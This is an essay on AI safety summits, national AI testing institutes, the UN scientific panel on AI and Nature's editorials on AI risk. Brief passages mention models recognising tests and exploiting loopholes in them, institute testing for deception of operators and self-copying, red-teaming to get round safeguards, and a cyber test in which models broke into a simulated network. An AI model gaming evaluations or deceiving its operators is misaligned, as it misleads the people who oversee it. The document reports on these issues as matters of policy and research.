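# Nature's coverage of AI safety institutes and international AI governance

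## What does Nature publish, and what happened at the AI summits and safety institutes?

Nature is a weekly scientific journal that Springer Nature publishes from London. It first appeared in 1869 and is known for its research papers, which outside specialists review before the journal accepts them. It is also a news magazine, whose reporters cover science, scientists and the governments that fund them. Since 2023, governments have tried to address the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day, by holding international summits, setting up state institutes to test the models and commissioning expert reviews of the science. Nature has reported on these efforts and has argued about how governments should conduct them.

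The section of Nature in which an opinion appears shows whose opinion it is. In news articles, reporters describe events and quote other people, and the opinions belong to the people quoted. Editorials are unsigned and give the journal's own view. Comment articles, World View columns and readers' letters are signed by outsiders, with whom the journal may disagree. A citation that reads only "Nature, 2023" tends to hide these differences, and readers can then mistake a columnist's opinion for peer-reviewed research. An article's DOI, its permanent identifying number, shows which kind it is, because after the publisher's prefix it starts with s41586 for research papers and d41586 for magazine pieces. This account of the coverage is based on titles, library records and published responses, not on the full articles.

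### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first AI summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that frontier AI carries serious risks and promised to study those risks together.

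The second day went further, but with fewer governments. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), "a number of countries" and the leading developers agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. China did not join this agreement. The wording was flexible and carried no penalties. Countries would develop testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation. The countries present also backed a review of the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, which became the International AI Safety Report.

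According to the chair's summary, some participants proposed going further by putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course", presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and letting governments test models early in training. The participants put these proposals off to later summits. Britain still has no law requiring developers to hand over models, so the first proposal is as relevant as it was in 2023.

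On the summit's opening day, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £300 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from the UK research funding agency UKRI, describes this as triple the sum in that spring's budget. The money would pay for Dawn, a Cambridge machine with over a thousand Intel graphics processors, and support Isambard-AI, a Bristol machine with over five thousand graphics processors. The two machines would raise Britain's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirtyfold. A US executive order of 30 October had directed the National Science Foundation to pilot a similar shared resource.

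That month, Nature published the news article *The world's week on AI safety: powerful computing efforts launched to boost research* (2023). The title's emphasis on computing makes sense for a readership of scientists, since academics who cannot get large machines depend on the companies they might want to scrutinise. The title also links the machines rather closely to safety, though UKRI lists their users generally as public researchers, academia and industry. The specific provision for safety was priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government testing team.

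The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Just before it, 25 experts, including Bengio, published an assessment in *Science*. According to the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the paper, they thought governments' first guidelines were "simply incommensurate" with the rapid progress many experts expected, and that it was time for concrete commitments.

The Seoul summit produced commitments, mostly from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The framework would state what level of risk the company would find intolerable, how it would tell whether a model was approaching that level, and what it would do then. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. These commitments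 are more specific than anything in the Bletchley papers. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, and no outside body can enforce the commitments.

The governments' main contribution in Seoul was a network of AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found that most of the institutes prioritise model evaluation, standards and international coordination, though the risks they study vary. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

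The change of vocabulary had begun in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, with safety as one theme among several. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity and warned against excessive regulation. China signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Published counts of the signatories range from 58 to 61, apparently because the list mixes states with the European Union and the African Union Commission, and because some names arrived late.

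The two governments refused for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, which is close to the opposite of Vance's objection. Still, the summits' emphasis clearly shifted from safety to prosperity. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes the same shift in the statements of the G7 group of rich democracies, where concern about safety had grown for some years.

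India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and the hosts focused on access to AI and its use for development.

### What the institutes can and cannot do

Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, do basic research on safety and pass information between companies, governments and the public. According to the paper, it "is not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

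The institute's first tests were to cover misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with biological or chemical weapons, and harm to society, such as bias and manipulation. They would also examine how easily people can get round a model's safeguards, and whether the model has abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. In practice, testers begin with automated question sets that measure a model's knowledge. Specialists then write prompts to try to get round its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Other tests give the model software tools and a long task to finish by itself, and some studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a web search.

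If a model completes a dangerous task in such testing, the testers know that it can, but they learn much less if it fails, because a better prompt or a longer run might have brought the ability out. The founding paper acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that safeguards work. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's own judgement from late November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

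The American institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards laboratory without regulatory powers, and had far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release, and it later tested models from both companies jointly with the British institute. The executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025. I found no Nature article on the US institute or on the Seoul or Paris summits.

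Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which removed much of the second of its four original areas. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test for what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would also assess foreign systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American products. Testing for the most serious kinds of misuse therefore survived in both countries. The larger loss was to the American institute's role as an international partner, because a body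 told to defend American companies abroad is not an obvious choice to make impartial judgments for other countries.

Events in September 2026 showed how much the British institute depends on goodwill. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. An administration official said American systems had to be secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, saying it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

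The White House then relented. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. The real gap was probably longer, because 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and Anthropic had begun to withhold models before the Politico story. The reversal removed an American objection but gave the institute no right of access, so companies can still refuse to share their models.

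Access was evidently working again by the end of the year. On 1 December 2026 the institute published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security reviewers had checked the network's design and nobody had planted a way in, but both models found one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

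Some of the conditions favoured the models. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and the institute disabled their cyber safeguards. The result therefore measures what the models can do, and is little guide to what a member of the public could get from them. It also shows why testers need a developer's help to see the underlying ability of a closed commercial model, since outsiders cannot simply switch off its safeguards.

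### Is Britain the capital of AI safety?

Nature published *A global capital for AI safety is emerging — and it's not in Silicon Valley* on 16 July 2026, two months before the dispute over access. The article's summary line places the capital in the United Kingdom, which "is gaining influence through its growing AI-safety ecosystem". Whether this holds depends on whether "capital" means the place where expertise gathers or the place where decisions are made.

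The case for the institute's expertise is strong. CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits it with evaluating more than 30 frontier models and finding major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users work towards biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

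Some of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figures seem to be misdescribed. They write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, but they link the number to the government's notice of the Seoul agreement. Ten countries, including Britain, signed that agreement, so the figure looks like a count of signatories. They also credit the ecosystem around the institute with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, but these figures seem to cover the whole AI assurance industry, much of which checks ordinary commercial products and has little to do with frontier models.

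Some of the AI Security Institute's work would continue despite another dispute with Washington, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. The institute's own tests found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than it measured through most of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to build on this independence by supporting British testing firms and researching neglected problems, such as how to trace what AI agents do.

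London looks much weaker as a place where decisions get made. The companies whose models matter most are largely American, and in September a White House office settled, for a while, who could see those models first. Britain has the power to legislate but has not used it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, itself part of the British ecosystem, observes that the country set up an institute and hosted a summit but, unlike the European Union, refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 had promised to fill this gap but had not yet done so. In October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

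The prime minister, Andy Burnham, offers the institute's expertise to other countries in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026). He also promises to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The budget provides another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for the institute. Burnham asks developers to be transparent and accept independent evaluation, but nothing in the announcement would compel them to do so.

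*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, treats the G20 presidency as a serious chance for Britain to lead on global guardrails, but holds that it needs the United States and China on board. An earlier Chatham House piece, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), urges Britain to work with other middle powers as well. That may be more achievable, though a coalition of countries that build few frontier models would still have to persuade the United States and China, which build most of them. Nature's title fairly describes where much of the testing and research happens, but it would be too generous as a description of who controls the models.

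## Does AI need a scientific panel like the one on climate?

Nature took up this question four years before the Bletchley Park summit. In August 2019, its editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) discussed a French and Canadian plan for an international committee to advise on the ethics of AI. The journal wanted the group "supported and shielded from undue influence". Such influence could come from governments or companies. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2019) had warned about companies earlier that year in a Nature opinion article, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. He accepted that their advice was essential, but argued that they should not keep the power they had gained to frame research on AI's effects, and that governments should make them share enough data for others to hold them accountable.

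Canada and France had announced their plan in December 2018. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, they modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the United States disliked the idea. Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI* describes a panel with a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups, which the two governments meant to launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz in the same month as Nature's editorial. Its purpose always differed somewhat from the IPCC's work of weighing evidence. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the panel would "support and guide" the development of AI, and its goals included innovation and economic growth.

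Little more than a year after the announcement, the project had become the Global Partnership on AI. It grew to 28 countries and the European Union and did research on a range of AI issues. Then the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the risks of advanced AI seem urgent, and the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024).

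### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, but scientists write its reports, which review published research. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the procedure. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's bureau of elected scientific leaders nominate experts to draft an outline. The governments then agree the scope, schedule and budget. The same three groups nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them, aiming to balance disciplines, regions and sexes.

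Outside experts volunteer to review the first draft of an IPCC report. Experts and governments then review the second draft, along with a draft of the short summary for policymakers. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every comment. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, according to an IPCC (2020) guide for reviewers.

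Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. They "accept" the full report without debating each sentence, which means they endorse it as comprehensive, objective and balanced. Governments therefore help word the summary, which ministers are most likely to read, but have much less control over the chapters that support it.

The line-by-line approval is partly diplomacy. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter whose author observed IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes how sentences become entangled with relations between states and with the UN climate negotiations. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Approval helps in later negotiations, because governments can hardly dispute sentences they have already approved. But a full assessment cycle typically takes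 five to seven years.

### Two bodies for AI

Two newer efforts review AI research for governments. A chair and a team of writers produce the International AI Safety Report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI panel, is a standing body of the United Nations.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments, with scientists as authors | A chair and over 30 writers, with an advisory panel of national nominees | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
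| Who chooses the experts | The bureau, largely from nominations | The chair chooses the writers | The UN Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Last word on the text | Authors for the chapters, governments and authors together for the summary | The chair and writing team | The panel |
| Scope | Climate science, effects and possible responses | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
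| Speed | Five to seven years a cycle | About a year | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None, though nominees comment on drafts | None |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |

The British government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the principles of the Safety Report, but it left out the IPCC's most distinctive step, government approval. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, appointed the writers and made the final decisions on scope and wording. Governments each nominated one person to the advisory panel. A nominee who still disagreed with the near-final text could have the objection noted but could not block publication. The Irish nominee objected to the 2024 interim report, finding its general tone "excessively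 negative".

This arrangement protects the text from governments, but the report still depends on Britain, which promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government (2025). The British AI Security Institute now shares the work with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The nominees in the 2026 edition come from three international organisations and 29 countries, including China but not the United States.

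The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". Some of its experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others expected serious dangers to public safety within a few years. But they agreed that researchers could not yet explain in understandable terms how these models arrive at their outputs.

A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes the year before. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable, because models more often recognised a test and exploited loopholes in it. The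 report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from its scope, partly to avoid overlap with the UN.

Nature reporter Elizabeth Gibney covered the UN's new panel in a 2026 news article, *UN creates new scientific AI advisory panel: what will it do?* The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it a fairly modest role. Members serve for three years. They summarise existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and publish shorter briefs when they see a need. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. Neither the panel nor the meeting can make binding rules.

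The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in August 2025. But when it appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The US delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN account of the meeting. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

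The panel first met in March and published the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. The members reported that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The members said they could not establish, among other things, whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons, and whether existing rules for AI work in practice.

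### How independent is the UN AI panel?

The panel has strong formal protection from governments. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN's *FAQ* on the panel states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". No country can have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each.

The UN panel's independence from industry is harder to judge. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Excluding employees of large technology firms would remove conflicts of interest but also expertise, because some of them know things about frontier models that few academics know.

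Donors could also influence the panel, which relies on voluntary contributions. Its report lists as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts. Under the resolution, members must disclose their interests to the UN and contributions should be public, but the members' disclosures do not have to be published. Publishing them would let outsiders judge such allegations.

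The UN panel's members elected Bengio co-chair on 3 March 2026, together with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, according to the UN's FAQ. He also chaired the second Safety Report, published a month earlier. Two other members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to that report.

None of this makes the panel beholden to a government or company, and Bengio has much less control at the UN, where he is one of 40 members who publish what they broadly agree on. Under the Safety Report's rules, he had the final say. Pouget and colleagues even recommended that a UN report and a separate report on advanced AI share some advisers or staff, though they warned against tying the two too closely together.

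The overlap weakens the two reports as checks on each other, so a conclusion that appears in both counts for rather less than two independent opinions. Both describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for its claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio has also taken public positions on policy, including in the 2024 *Science* paper that found governments' guidelines inadequate. This is a reason to want a co-chair and other members who will argue with him, but not a reason to exclude him.

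### The case for agreeing on the facts first

Supporters of a panel like the IPCC think governments should agree on what is known before they negotiate over what to do. When he launched the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel had supplied the science and that the Global Dialogue the following week would begin to "turn science into shared action" (UN, 2026). Pouget and colleagues argue that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation required shared scientific understanding, but they accept that it does not guarantee cooperation. Global emissions, for example, have risen a good deal since the IPCC's first report in 1990.

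The argument for a panel is stronger for countries that have no other way to learn the facts. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Without an international panel, these countries often have to rely on what AI companies, or the two governments with the most powerful AI industries, choose to tell them.

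Still, AI differs from the climate in ways that might make such a panel fail, most obviously in how fast it changes. The preliminary report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle, though few trends hold steady for that long. A report produced on that timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

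The designers of both AI bodies responded to this by making them work faster. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report within three months of its first meeting. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced that on 21 September 2026 the panel also published a brief on a security breach by AI agents that summer. This shows that the panel can respond to events between annual reports.

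But the UN panel's speed left less time for review. The IPCC's long cycle allows two rounds of review, whereas the UN panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after its preliminary report. Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also hasn't yet shown that it can keep to a yearly timetable. The UN had expected a full annual report in July 2026, but the panel delivered a preliminary one, with the first comprehensive report due in 2027, according to the UN (2026) press release. Even a yearly report will become outdated quickly, but readers can compare editions to see how the evidence changed.

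Secrecy is a harder problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. According to the preliminary report, the companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. A panel that summarizes published research will have the same gaps in its evidence.

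One reply is that a panel need not restrict itself to academic journals. The IPCC uses reports from governments and industry, provided its authors check their quality, and the Safety Report's rules also allow sources without peer review. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed drafts of the 2026 Safety Report. Their review helps correct mistakes about what they have published, but it does not oblige them to reveal anything else, and it gives them a chance to influence the text.

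State institutes such as Britain's can fill some of the gap, but they also need the companies' cooperation. The UN panel can ask for unpublished data but cannot demand it. The most direct remedy is therefore still Benkler's 2019 proposal that governments insist on access to data, which requires legislation. The panel can publish a list of what is missing, which would make it harder for companies and governments to pretend that the evidence is complete.

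### Would rival governments ever agree?

The leading countries also compete in AI for economic and military advantage. The United States says the UN should not be doing this work at all. China, whose own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) opened in Shanghai in July 2026, wants the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. The two powers were moving further apart that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If their delegates had to approve a summary line by line, they might remove its most important points or never finish.

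The UN avoided this danger by giving governments no vote on the text. Neither the US nor China can block a finding, and American and Chinese scientists can agree on evidence even when their governments do not. The AI panel's main disadvantage compared with the IPCC is that neither government has endorsed its findings, so either can ignore them with little consequence.

The choice was controversial. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and more say in who joined it, while richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* had proposed a council of 40 member states alongside the experts. Pouget and colleagues had gone further, proposing that the UN run a slow, broad process with deep government involvement,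 like the IPCC's, while independent scientists produced a separate yearly report on advanced AI. They warned that a panel of scientists under the UN might say too little about the gravest risks and still fail to win governments' support.

The preliminary report does not bear out the first half of that warning, since it states plainly that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. The second half looks more serious after the American vote, but requiring governments to approve the report would probably not have solved the problem. A government that rejects the UN's authority over AI would have had far more reason to delay a UN text than to help it through.

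The panel could borrow a less demanding practice from the IPCC by sending its drafts to governments and outside experts and publishing their comments with its replies. It could still keep the final decision for itself. Governments would then have to make their objections in public, and readers could see which ones the panel had rejected and why. The resolution allows this, since it lets the panel write its own working rules. In February, Britain's delegate asked for the members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided.

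They have a practical reason to do so soon. The next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. Later that year, the General Assembly will review the wider agreement on digital cooperation that led to the panel, and member states may decide then whether the panel continues in its present form.

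## What have Nature's editorials argued about AI risk, and do the arguments hold?

In 2016 Nature took the side of people who worried about advanced AI. That January the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its mocking annual "Luddite Award" to a loose group of scientists and public figures, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, for warning that AI could doom humanity. ITIF (2016) complained that such alarm distracted people from AI's benefits and could discourage investment. Nature replied on 26 April with the editorial *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016). In *Artificial concerns?*, a piece for the bioethics site BioEdge dated 30 April, Symons (2016) wrote that the editorial defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking in a "scathing critique" of the think tank.

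Nature accepted that machines that outperform people at everything might improve themselves beyond human control, and that their interests might conflict with ours. It wrote that this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted". But it thought treating every worry about AI as a worry about that scenario was misleading, because narrower systems were dangerous too. It listed mass surveillance, cyberattacks on cities and industries that depend too heavily on AI, and weapons that make lethal decisions on their own. Symons also quotes a passage in which Nature called the prospect of permanent mass unemployment "perhaps all too real".

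By June 2023 Nature had become much more critical of talk about the extreme scenario. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, had published a statement, signed by some leading AI experts, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* followed a few weeks later and made two main objections. It argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them, which helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Nature that industry leaders' open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

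ITIF had expected warnings of doom to drive investment away, whereas Nature expected them to attract it. Both effects are plausible, because a warning about all-powerful machines may give investors a reason to buy and legislators a reason to regulate.

It is hard to tell how far Nature's view changed, because different people may have written these two unsigned editorials, and others chose which passages to quote for their own purposes. Those passages do show a steady concern with present harms, but the treatment of the extreme scenario changed. Nature refused to discount it in 2016 but contrasted it with "actual risks" in 2023. Later titles suggest that the journal had again become more worried about powerful systems. Nature's *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (2024) urged scientists in universities and companies to supervise AI together as firms pursued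 human-level intelligence. In January 2026 the journal called on the world to unite on "AI safety". Neither title amounts to a retraction of the 2023 view, though, since "AI safety" can cover a biased hiring program as well as a loss of human control.

### The case for putting present harms first

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made this case at length in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024). They start from harms that already have victims, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of pay. An investigator can count such cases, find out who was responsible and check whether a new rule reduces them, none of which is possible for extinction. Hanna and Bender also distrust the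 research behind the warnings, because much of it comes from companies that withhold the data others would need to test it. And they think dramatic warnings let companies look responsible without giving up much. In the summer of 2023, for example, executives met President Biden and made what Hanna and Bender call "toothless" voluntary commitments on the gravest risks.

Work on present harms may also reduce later ones. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards and three co-authors, warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence will distract regulators from surveillance, manipulation and military misuse. It argues that more groups can agree to act on these problems, and that doing so would help prevent longer-term disasters. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that companies were investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harm from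 existing products. They thought that only research covering the people and institutions around an AI system, as well as the software, could limit both current and future dangers.

Hanna and Bender denied that language models could reason at all. That is hard to defend now that the best models solve most of the problems on a difficult test of mathematical research. But their complaint that companies steer attention away from people the companies have already harmed does not depend on how capable the models are.

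### Price and Connelly's reply

The sharpest published reply to Nature came within a month. In *Nature and the Machines*, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) argued that Nature was in no position to dismiss the possibility that AI threatens humanity, though they did not try to show that it does. They were hardly neutral, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director.

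They began by calling it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. The two kinds of risk are also connected. If addictive algorithms are worsening a mental health crisis, they weaken society's ability to deal with every other threat. People who don't follow the newest systems closely will miss some near-term dangers, such as the use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction.

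This is correct, but regulators and legislators have limited time and money, so one concern can still displace another. The record since 2023 is mixed. The British institute stopped working on bias in 2025, and the International AI Safety Report later dropped bias and privacy from its scope. These changes look like the displacement Nature feared, but fear of extinction is not an obvious explanation for the British cut. The government made it just as political interest was moving from safety to growth, and it kept the work on crime and cyberattacks.

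Price and Connelly mainly argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals therefore test many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they miss very few heart attacks. Their longest example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals on the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them the day before the launch. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated it at about one in 100.

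For AI, the paper proposes a much stricter standard, based roughly on aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 commercial flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three flights a year end in a serious accident, the rate is one in about 12 million, which the paper gives as roughly one in ten million. It calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

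The figure is less useful than it looks because it has no stated unit. An airline's risk is per flight, but the AI figure could be per model, per year or for the whole future of the technology. If it is one in ten million per model, a hundred new models a year would bring the annual risk to about one in 100,000, the level NASA's managers claimed for a single launch.

The bound is also far too generous under the argument's own rule that the acceptable probability should fall in proportion to the lives at stake. A typical airliner might carry 200 people, and there are eight billion people on Earth, 40 million times as many. Scaling by that factor gives an acceptable probability of one in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology was that safe. A developer could not prove compliance even with the looser bound, because aviation safety figures come from counting crashes and there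 is no comparable record for human extinction.

The argument from error does work well as an objection to Nature, though. A journal that tells people to stop discussing a catastrophe needs some reason to think it extremely unlikely. Nature's two complaints don't provide one, because they concern the effects of the discussion and would be just as true if the danger were real. The editorial's last lines contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which suggests that the journal did not think existential risks were real. That makes it harder to defend the title as advice about priorities, which would need no estimate of the probability.

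Price and Connelly's point about expertise is only half convincing. They are right that some of the field's leading scientists had raised the alarm, and that Nature's editors had no comparable body of experts on the other side. But the experts disagreed, as Price and Connelly acknowledge, and Nature had spoken to many AI researchers and ethicists who were frustrated by the doomsday talk. Price and Connelly also advise institutions to heed experts' warnings only "insofar as you can tell who they are", and Kak's complaint was that industry leaders had been deciding who the experts were.

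Price and Connelly offer little on the question of who controls the debate. They treat attacks on the motives of people who give warnings as something to ignore unless the attacks affect the credibility of the advice. That approach suits the Challenger engineers, who argued against their employer's interests, much better than it suits an AI executive, who may profit from the belief that the company's product is almost unimaginably powerful. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for confirmation from people who don't share it, though it doesn't make a warning false.

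Not everyone in the industry favours talk of extinction, either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the piece calling existential risk an illusion, is a vice-president at Google. The way to fix a narrow debate is to bring in more people, whichever risks they end up discussing. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

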